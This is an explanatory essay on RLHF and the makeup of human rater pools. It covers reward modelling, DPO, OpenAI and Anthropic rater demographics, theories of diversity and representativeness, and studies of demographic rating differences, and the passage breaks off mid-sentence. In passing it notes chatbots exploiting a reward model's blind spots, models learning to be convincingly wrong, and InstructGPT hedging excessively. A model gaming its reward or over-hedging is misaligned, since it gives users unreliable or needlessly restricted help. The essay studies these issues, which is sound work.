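# Widening the pool of human raters in RLHF, and the limits on who can do annotation work

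## What is RLHF, and who have its raters been?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model, usually a chatbot, on people's judgements of its output. A paid rater reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model towards the kind of answer raters tended to pick. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it on programs that summarise text, and by 2022 were applying it to general-purpose assistants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls it the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals.

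RLHF is needed because a language model first learns to predict the next words of a text, and it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in the texts it learns from. RLHF corrects this using the judgments of raters, who are paid to assess the model's answers. Coyne notes that few datasets of their ratings come from anything like a cross-section of the public, because ratings are expensive and developers rely on online crowdworkers. An obvious remedy is to recruit more kinds of people, but whether that would help depends on the many steps between a rater's opinion and the model's behaviour.

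### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's behaviour

InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built on its language model GPT-3, is a useful example because OpenAI published so much about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, using a set of about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in). Raters then ranked between four and nine candidate answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs (A over B, A over C and so on) and ranking nine yields 36, so the preference data held far more pairs than prompts.

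The next step is the reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to give any answer a single number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so a rater should choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters. If the scores are equal, a rater should choose each answer 50 times in 100.

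Training adjusts the reward model's scores until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. When the rater picks B, training pushes the two scores closer together.

The formula includes a score for each answer but nothing about the rater. A 73 per cent preference for A could therefore come from raters who each waver between A and B, or from a group in which 73 per cent always prefer A and 27 per cent always prefer B. Treating ratings from different people as if they came from one person with one set of preferences is called pooling, and it can leave a minority without influence on the result.

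In the last stage the chatbot writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such answers, on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model standing in for a few dozen people throughout. The score also carries a deduction that grows as the chatbot drifts away from the version it started as:

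score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

OpenAI set β, the strength of the deduction, at 0.02. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the deduction is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the deduction the chatbot can start producing text for which a high score means little.

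Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting version as the baseline. DPO has caught on, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a paper on refining it, calls the DPO objective the foundation of modern preference alignment. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), as its title indicates, treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry formula and the same kind of preference data, so who did the rating matters just as much with DPO.

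### Who decides what

Rating is only one of the ways people influence RLHF. Coyne lists four sets of decisions that its designers make: whom to select as raters, what to tell them, how to check their ratings, and how to combine ratings that differ.

Researchers at OpenAI wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were therefore "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the raters. They also changed the instructions during the project. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater might well have given the same two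 answers opposite ratings before and after the change.

Anthropic went about it differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly left raters to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, beyond telling them that lying isn't helpful. They did not screen on agreement. Instead they spot-checked how people wrote, on the conjecture that good writers who held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers. When they later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples, the two matched about 63 per cent of the time, where coin tosses would have matched half the time. (InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.)

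Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did much to combine raters' judgments. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost, so disagreements between raters seldom appeared in the data. Anthropic's interface let raters record how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

The customers whose prompts were used to train InstructGPT also shaped the model, although they didn't rate its outputs. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

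### The raters of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, an annotation company. It wanted people alert to the sensitivities of different groups, but the researchers state that they could not hire by demographic criteria for legal reasons. Instead, they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and took the answers into account.

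Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people per task for small online jobs. It invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification, and added others from Upwork. It had tried the general and international Mechanical Turk population and found the data considerably worse. It based that judgment on spot-checks and did no systematic study, so the evidence for excluding most of the world is weak.

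Both companies surveyed their raters. Anthropic reported separately on a "select" group, who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a general group, who worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers from the model.

| | InstructGPT (19 respondents) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
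| 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 3% | 11% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The two pools were very different. OpenAI's raters were young and, judging by the survey, more of them were Asian than American. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of respondents, and Americans 17 per cent. However, fewer than half of the contractors may have answered, and 22 per cent of such a small survey is about four people. Anthropic's raters all worked from the United States and were mostly white. Only one of the 115 in the general group was Hispanic, far below the Hispanic share of the US population. Both pools were well educated and included almost nobody over 65.

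A pool of raters can also look varied on a survey form when a few of its members supply most of the ratings. At one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data, and the researchers picked their select Mechanical Turk workers from this group.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether they had merely fitted InstructGPT to 40 people's tastes. New raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters they had learned from. The results suggest that InstructGPT wasn't just fitted to individual quirks, but they are much weaker evidence that raters' backgrounds didn't matter, because the new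 raters came through the same vendors. The comparison with GPT-3 was also an easy test, since people of most backgrounds would probably prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't.

### What developers disclose now

The 2022 figures are old, and newer information is scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 possible disclosures. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, and training data was among the topics developers disclosed least about. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Wan and colleagues had substantially rewritten the questions since the previous edition, which may explain some of the fall, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

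Three of the 100 questions concern the people who produce training data. They cover a developer's five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions for each, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections. A developer could answer all three in full without disclosing the workers' age, ethnicity, religion, politics or first language, or how much of the data each person supplied. An outsider can therefore learn more about the make-up of the rater pool from the two 2022 surveys than from full answers to these questions today.

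Companies' reporting on their raters had not obviously improved by 2026. Coyne found the justifications in technical reports for choices about raters "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated", and the company rater pools Coyne classifies date from 2022 or earlier. Companies may also be using fewer human raters. In the 2024 transparency index, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, and Coyne calls AI feedback, in which a model does the rating, a major new trend.

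### Three things that "bias" can mean

Talk of biased raters tends to run together three problems with different causes.

A rater pool can differ from the people whom the model affects. A pool with nobody over 65 leaves out older people, but their absence may not affect the ratings, since people of different ages often agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they could trust a high score to predict that users would like the model's answers if their raters represented those users well. They also saw a possible effect of a gap between raters and users when they asked their model whether two men should be allowed to marry. It replied with US law and US public opinion, which they thought was probably a result of training in English by US-based raters.

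Ratings can also fail to reflect what raters think. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, presumably because they had not checked them. Instructions can distort ratings too. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told raters to reward humility. Coyne points out that raters told to judge whether an answer is "harmless" must guess whether to apply company policy, the community's standard or their own. If they guess company policy, their ratings reveal nothing about their own views, and hiring from more countries does not fix that.

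By a biased chatbot, most users probably mean one that gives prejudiced or one-sided answers, and raters are only one possible source of that bias. Ouyang and colleagues tested for it with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on the sentence pairs. At Anthropic, RLHF made the model's tone more positive towards every racial and religious group but did not remove the bias. The trained model's gender biases closely tracked those the underlying language model had before any rater saw an answer.

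Progress on one of these problems therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the others. If a representative sample of a prejudiced public rated with complete candour, there would be no gap and no misreporting, but the ratings could still train a prejudiced model. A narrow pool under strict instructions might produce a fairly even-handed model, though its ratings would be weak evidence of what the raters believe. A developer who recruits a wider pool and publishes its demographics has shown that the gap is smaller, but someone still has to test the chatbot to find out whether it is less biased.

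## What is a wider pool of raters meant to achieve?

Hiring more kinds of people is an improvement only if it serves some purpose, and developers seldom say which. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that raters might be doing, each of which calls for different people. They might be applying the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for (extension), telling the designers something they don't know (evidence), or helping to decide how the chatbot should behave because they have a right to (authority).

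### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, the ideal rater picks the answers the designers would have picked. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound neutral rather than excited. Neither tone is objectively right, and Coyne thinks a company is entitled to choose how its own product talks, so the designers can overrule a rater who disagrees. The pool doesn't need to be diverse or representative, and Coyne would even expect it to lean towards people who resemble the designers. OpenAI's preference for raters who agreed with its researchers makes sense for this purpose, though it would be a strange way to consult the public.

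If raters' judgments are treated as evidence, a rater's disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, and the right people to ask depend on the question. A company should ask pharmacists whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine, since a representative sample of the public would mostly be guessing. It should ask a representative sample whether they mind a chatbot repeating an offensive word from a popular song, because the public's reaction is what it wants to measure. When a phrase might insult a particular community, members of that community may recognise an insult that everyone else reads as harmless. Coyne argues that for harms like these, having diverse raters matters more than matching the proportions of the population, because the company wants to catch as many kinds of harm as it can.

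How a chatbot should discuss abortion is a better fit for authority. Reasonable people persistently disagree about it, and no expert can settle the matter for them. Coyne suggests that raters could act here as a "mini-legislature", whose verdict counts because of who gave it and not because it is likely to be correct. A lone rater has no such standing. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to defer to them. (Public consultation is another possible source of authority.)

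Some of these goals conflict. A company can't claim that its raters represent the public if it drops those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", where a company credits experts or the public with decisions it made itself. Coyne proposes splitting the work so that medical accuracy, offensiveness and political controversy each have their own raters and instructions. That would cost more, and as Coyne admits, someone would still have to decide what to do when two of these goals conflict.

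### Diverse is not the same as representative

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends a pool of raters that "reflects the diversity of the target population". This could mean that the pool should contain many kinds of people, or that it should contain them in the right proportions. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) shows how much these two aims can differ by comparing three ways of choosing people from a population with four ethnic groups.

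| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pool A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pool B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pool C | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If diversity means balance between groups, pool A is as diverse as a pool can be, although it under-represents the largest group. Pools B and C tie, since each leaves out one group and draws 60 per cent of its members from another. B is more representative because its shares differ from the population's by 20 points for two groups, while C's differ by 40. But if group 1 has long held most positions of power and kept group 4 out of them, C may be the more diverse pool in the sense Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call normic, meaning how far a pool departs from the dominant group. A company that announces a "diverse" pool could mean that it is balanced, representative or diverse in the normic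 sense.

The choice matters most for small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random sample of 40 people, about the size of InstructGPT's pool, has a 45 per cent chance of including nobody from it. If three randomly chosen people rate each answer and the majority wins, members of the group will make up the majority for about one answer in 850. So a perfectly representative sample gives the group almost no weight, except where other raters happen to agree with it.

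A small group's opinions are also hard to estimate. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for estimating the opinions of groups of raters and tests it on simulated ratings in which the minority's share ranges from 10 to 50 per cent. The method needed more ratings to recover the minority's true opinion as that share shrank, so it would presumably need even more for a 2 per cent group.

Survey statisticians have a partial solution. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method and not of the sample. A company could recruit 100 people from the 2 per cent group into a pool of 1,000, then give each of their ratings a fifth of the normal weight when estimating the whole population's views. The extra recruits give a decent picture of the group, and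 the weighting restores the proportions. This only works if the dataset keeps each person's ratings separate, which is one reason to welcome the call in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* for developers to release them that way. HelpSteer2, a public set of preference data, at first included only the average of five people's scores.

Weighting doesn't settle how much influence the group should have. If raters are there as an authority, 2 per cent of the influence may be the group's fair share, although Coyne notes that some people think minorities should have more influence than their numbers warrant. If raters are there to detect insults, it is counterproductive to reduce the weight of the people best placed to detect them.

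### When another perspective adds information

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for diversity on epistemic grounds (it produces better knowledge) and ethical ones. Their epistemic argument starts from the fact that knowledge is spread across people, so a firm reviewing its weaknesses learns more from staff at every level than from top management alone. Comparing viewpoints also exposes blind spots. During the coronavirus pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped show that the public debate had focused too heavily on health at the expense of concerns such as social justice. Social position also affects what people notice. For example, primatologists overlooked the active role of females in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field.

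These are good examples, but the people in them could explain what they had noticed, and others could respond. A rater who sits alone and clicks on answer A has no chance to explain or discuss the choice. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a choice between two answers doesn't reveal the rater's reasons, or whether they were thinking of their own tastes or of the public good.

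Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that diversity helps most when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, and that it may do little for routine work. It also helps more when people exchange reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a subtle privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues can learn from her if she explains the risk, but if she can only submit a rating and the majority decides, her discovery looks like a mistake. Recruiting a more varied group won't fix that, so the two suggest asking raters to justify their judgements and showing them the justifications of people who disagree.

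This suggests, as a rough test, that a rating carries information if other raters would change theirs on hearing the reason for it. They would if the reason was that a phrase is a slur, but a rater who just likes short answers has only expressed a preference, which amounts to a vote. Most ratings of how a chatbot discusses abortion would also be votes, though a person who has tried to get an abortion may know that an answer leaves out something a patient needs.

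Demographic categories are a poor guide to who has this sort of knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy which holds that members of marginalised groups can come to understand their own circumstances better than outsiders do. On their account, people gain this understanding by reflecting on and resisting oppression with others, so belonging to the group makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations. That may well be the best way to find people who recognise hate speech, but it is a bad way to find out what the group as a whole prefers, because activists can differ from the rest of their group.

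A rating can also fail to convey either information or a real preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion and make up preferences on the spot. In work it cites from 1964, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random replies. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that many verdicts depended on people who answered inconsistently, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. Consistency checks also miss raters who consistently interpret the same question differently. One may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another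 as "emotionally supportive", so a badly worded question produces what looks like a clash of values.

### Are people owed a say?

González Barman and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that inclusive feedback helps keep AI systems from perpetuating existing moral biases and inequalities. This is largely a prediction about results, which experiments can test. Another ethical argument, which doesn't depend on results, is that the people a chatbot affects are entitled to some influence over it, even if experts would have made better choices.

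Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find this claim harder to defend than it looks. If an AI assistant refuses to buy you meat because its makers disapprove, they have imposed their values on you, but they have coerced you only if you can't easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. The case for giving the public a say therefore gets stronger as a system becomes harder to avoid. A choice of assistants with different values would also answer the complaint, without a representative pool of raters.

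Justifying a democratic procedure also leads to a regress, because the procedure needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and somebody has to justify those rules to people who reject them. Steingrüber and Baum don't think this objection is decisive, and they favour some mixture of expert judgement and public input. They add that using RLHF doesn't make the result democratic, because RLHF is a technique for getting norms into a model and works just as well with norms chosen by experts as with norms chosen by the public.

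### The case against widening the pool

Popularity is irrelevant on tasks that have right answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that raters without expertise reward fluent, confident and long answers, which teaches models to be convincingly wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding raters can help or hurt. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Diversity can make raters more independent, since people with different backgrounds are less likely to share the same mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that even clinicians disagree in meaningful ways when they label medical data.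 For factual questions, it is therefore sensible to recruit varied people who know the subject.

A second objection is that some preferences are harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. They also calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find majorities rejecting homosexuality, although that total includes the minorities who disagree. They write that faithfully representing everyone's prejudices "gives bias a menu". Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. For example, they report that 68 per cent of Europeans say bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe that and still disapprove of it.

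They propose training AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and letting its values vary only once those requirements are met. This leaves plenty of room for different raters, since they consider career advice incompetent if it assumes everyone is an individualist. But the requirements don't obviously exclude the preferences that worry them. An accurate AI couldn't tell people that homosexuality is a disease, but it could still disapprove of it. González Barman and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary instead, which would exclude such preferences more directly but is openly a moral commitment. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, not as the final standard. None of this favours a narrow pool, whose members have prejudices too, but somebody has to set limits on what any pool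 can decide.

The last objection is that rating answers for pay is a very limited form of participation. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warned of "participation-washing", and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that some participatory projects merely help to refine a system while others aim to empower communities. Paid rating is usually the first kind. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, add that heavy workloads and strict quality requirements push raters to guess what the client wants, as vague instructions already do.

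How much power raters need depends on whether they are meant to provide evidence or exercise authority. People who answer an opinion poll have no power over what happens next, but their answers are still informative if they are sincere. A company that wants evidence can therefore give raters little power, provided it stops rewarding them for guessing what it wants. Coyne points out that governments sometimes create independent agencies to supervise the government itself. A company that wanted its raters to have real authority would have to do something similar, by committing in advance to train on their verdicts even where its own staff disagreed.

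## Do people from different backgrounds rate the same answers differently?

Recruiting more kinds of people gains a company little if they all give the same ratings, whether it wants raters for evidence or for authority. Groups do often differ on average, typically by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. But some of the best-known differences disappear under stricter analysis, and age, race and sex poorly predict how a particular person will rate. Much of the evidence comes from ratings of offensive comments, because researchers have published more individual ratings for those than for anything else. It therefore applies only indirectly to chatbots.

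### Studies that found differences

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks. In one, 262 people scored Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). In another, 506 people scored work emails for politeness on a similar scale. The table gives the gaps between groups' average scores, after allowing for differences between the comments or emails.

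| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters compared with Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White compared with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic compared with Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

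Black raters scored the same Reddit comment about 0.29 points higher for offensiveness than white raters did. They also gave office emails higher scores for politeness, as did people in their early sixties. Perhaps both groups find Reddit ruder and office emails more courteous, or they use the top of the scale more. Which explanation is right matters for RLHF, because a rater who adds a third of a point to every score will still pick the same answer when comparing two.

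Groups also differed on a reading test with right answers, where differences in values are unlikely to explain the gap. People with graduate degrees scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than people who had stopped at high school.

Pei and Jurgens drew a further conclusion that their data doesn't support. Other raters had already scored the same Reddit comments for an earlier dataset. White raters' average scores correlated with those earlier scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' at only about 0.4, so Pei and Jurgens inferred that the earlier raters were probably mostly white. But each comment had about nine raters, of whom only about one would be Black in a sample that matches the population. One person's score is much noisier than the average of six people's, and noise lowers a correlation. POPQUORN's raters agreed with one another weakly, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and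 1 is perfect agreement. From that figure, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability = 0.29k / (1 + 0.29(k − 1))

The reliability of the scores is 0.78 for the average of about nine raters and 0.29 for a single rater. The nine-rater average correlated with the earlier scores at 0.67, so a single rater's scores should correlate with them at about 0.67 × √(0.29/0.78), or 0.41, whatever the rater's race.

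*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied judgments of fairness instead of offensiveness. The researchers showed 1,000 people, half from Prolific and half from Mechanical Turk, pairs of often toxic comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. For each of 20 pairs, each person said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers chose the 1,500 pairs in the study because earlier raters had disagreed on them.

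Education made the most difference. People whose education ended at high school were less likely than graduates to accept unequal treatment, with 0.79 times the odds. If 30 per cent of graduates accepted it, about 25 per cent of the high-school group would. Independents accepted it less often than Democrats. The paper's abstract also lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the significant gaps, but those gaps appeared only when Lerner and colleagues asked people to guess what the average American would say. Race, LGBTQ+ identity and gender had no significant effect on people's own opinions.

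The instructions reversed the effect of age. People aged 38 and over were less willing than younger people to accept unequal treatment themselves (0.85 times the odds), but more likely to think the average American would accept it (1.27 times the odds). These directions follow the odds ratios in the paper's table; its prose describes both effects the other way round. A company that leaves raters unsure whose standard to apply could therefore mistake which age group is more accepting of unequal treatment.

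In Google's *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most datasets have three to five raters for each item, which is far too few to compare groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. The ranking of ethnic groups by how much their members agreed with one another depended on the measure, with Latine raters agreeing most on one and white raters on two others.

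The clearest gap in DICES is between public raters and Google's in-house safety experts, who disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

### What stricter analysis leaves

POPQUORN's raters each scored 50 comments, and Pei and Jurgens's statistical model treats those scores as if they came from 50 different people. That makes the group differences look more certain than they are. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in scores, beyond what the comments themselves explain, comes from some people being harsher than others. The usual correction, known as the design effect, is then

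1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

and the margins of error should be √5.9, or about 2.4, times as wide. The gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness was about four standard errors in the original analysis, but would be only 1.7 after this correction, short of the usual threshold of about two. The gap between the early sixties and the youngest group would survive. The tenth is only an illustration, but some such correction is necessary, and Lerner and colleagues' regression has no term for individual raters either.

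In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness scores, adding a separate term for each rater, and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Groups did differ in how they responded to particular kinds of comment. Hateful words affected older raters' scores more, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people such as Donald Trump. In a second dataset, of hate-speech ratings by 1,385 people, no trait had a clear effect alone, but age and politics did in combination. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

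Maurer and colleagues considered thousands of possible effects using a method that pulls small, uncertain ones towards zero, so they could easily have missed a real gap of 0.2 points. Their results give good reason to doubt POPQUORN's individual figures, but weaker reason to conclude that the groups don't differ.

They also tested whether such patterns recur by randomly splitting 4,309 toxicity raters from several countries into two demographically similar halves and analysing each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The strength of people's moral concern for protecting the vulnerable was the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves. Egyptian raters' distinctive response to abusive words appeared in only one. A company that recruited a second pool with the same demographics should therefore expect some of the first pool's patterns to disappear.

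The results still give some support to targeted recruitment. Women seemed to rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did, and Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate such comments. Recruiting for specific backgrounds only where they are most likely to matter would cost less than having a broad panel rate everything.

Other recent work also finds that demographics explain little. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which analyses labels for sexist tweets, differences between the tweets account for 92 per cent of the variation, and demographics and unexplained error account for the rest. Gender and age had no significant effect, but raters from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist, so where half the comparison group said yes,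 only about 6 per cent of the African raters would. A group can evidently differ this much and still account for little of the total variation, particularly if it is small. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

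*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide the strongest evidence that background hardly matters. The researchers asked 550 people, mostly in the US and the UK, about 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. One dilemma was whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland before a sale ended in five minutes, without first checking work dates or savings, and all ten raters said to wait. The researchers counted how often people chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option. Women chose the empathetic option 41 per cent of the time and men 43 per cent. American and English raters were within 4 points of each other on every trait. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points, on empathy, with the youngest raters scoring highest.

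But these rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide disagreement about particular ones. If women chose the empathetic option in one half of the dilemmas and men chose it in the other half, both would have a rate of 50 per cent despite never agreeing. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to rule out milder versions of this. The study also has no breakdown by race, education or politics, where POPQUORN and Lerner and colleagues found several of their larger gaps.

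### Predicting a person and predicting a pool

A small example helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups choose between answers A and B, and 55 per cent of the first group prefer A, compared with 45 per cent of the second. With this many people, chance would almost never produce a 10-point gap, so the groups really do differ.

Someone guessing one person's choice would be right 50 times in 100 without knowing the person's group and 55 times in 100 knowing it. Group membership accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in choices (0.05² divided by 0.25), and the other 99 per cent is among people in the same group.

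A trait that is almost useless for predicting one person's choice can still decide which answer a pool prefers. A panel of 101 people from the first group would choose A about 84 per cent of the time, while a panel from the second group would choose it only 16 per cent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the first group's choices would score A 0.2 higher than B, and one fitted to the second group's choices would score B 0.2 higher than A.

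A 10-point gap between two groups leads them to choose different answers only when opinion is closely divided. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other preferred A, both groups would still choose A. The share of variation that demographics explain also depends heavily on the items. Raters will look more alike on a dataset that mixes blatant sexism with harmless tweets than on one that contains only contested cases.

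*Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some researchers who reported that demographic data improved predictions of individual raters' choices had compared their models only with models given no information about the rater. They hadn't compared them with models given each rater's identity. A combination of age, race, education and job can identify one person in a small pool, so a model may use it to learn that person's habits rather than anything general about the group.

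Census categories only weakly predict people's opinions. That is a good reason not to infer opinions from those categories or treat one Black rater as a spokesperson for all Black people, but it doesn't justify ignoring the make-up of the pool.

### Values or noise?

Some of the variation in ratings comes from individual raters being inconsistent. If a rater scores the same answer 30 one day and 70 the next, no stable trait can explain the change. This may be part of the reason demographics explain little of the variation.

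Ghafouri and colleagues rank ratings by how much information they carry about a rater's values. Non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion, rank lowest. Constructed preferences, which people make up on the spot, carry some information. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and when the wording changes. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for measurement artefacts, where the rater has misunderstood the task.

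The researchers looked for inconsistency in individual people's scores in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, 20 per cent were inconsistent in the main analysis, but about 55 per cent were in a much larger set of pairs in the appendix, so the true rate is uncertain.

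The most telling cases are those in which someone scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They had selected these cases because the scores clashed, so it doesn't follow that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes.

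The researchers' evidence on wording is more debatable. For the three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, about one in six raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. In one pair, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters on average scored the first request 15 points higher, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference.

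To compare raters overall, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

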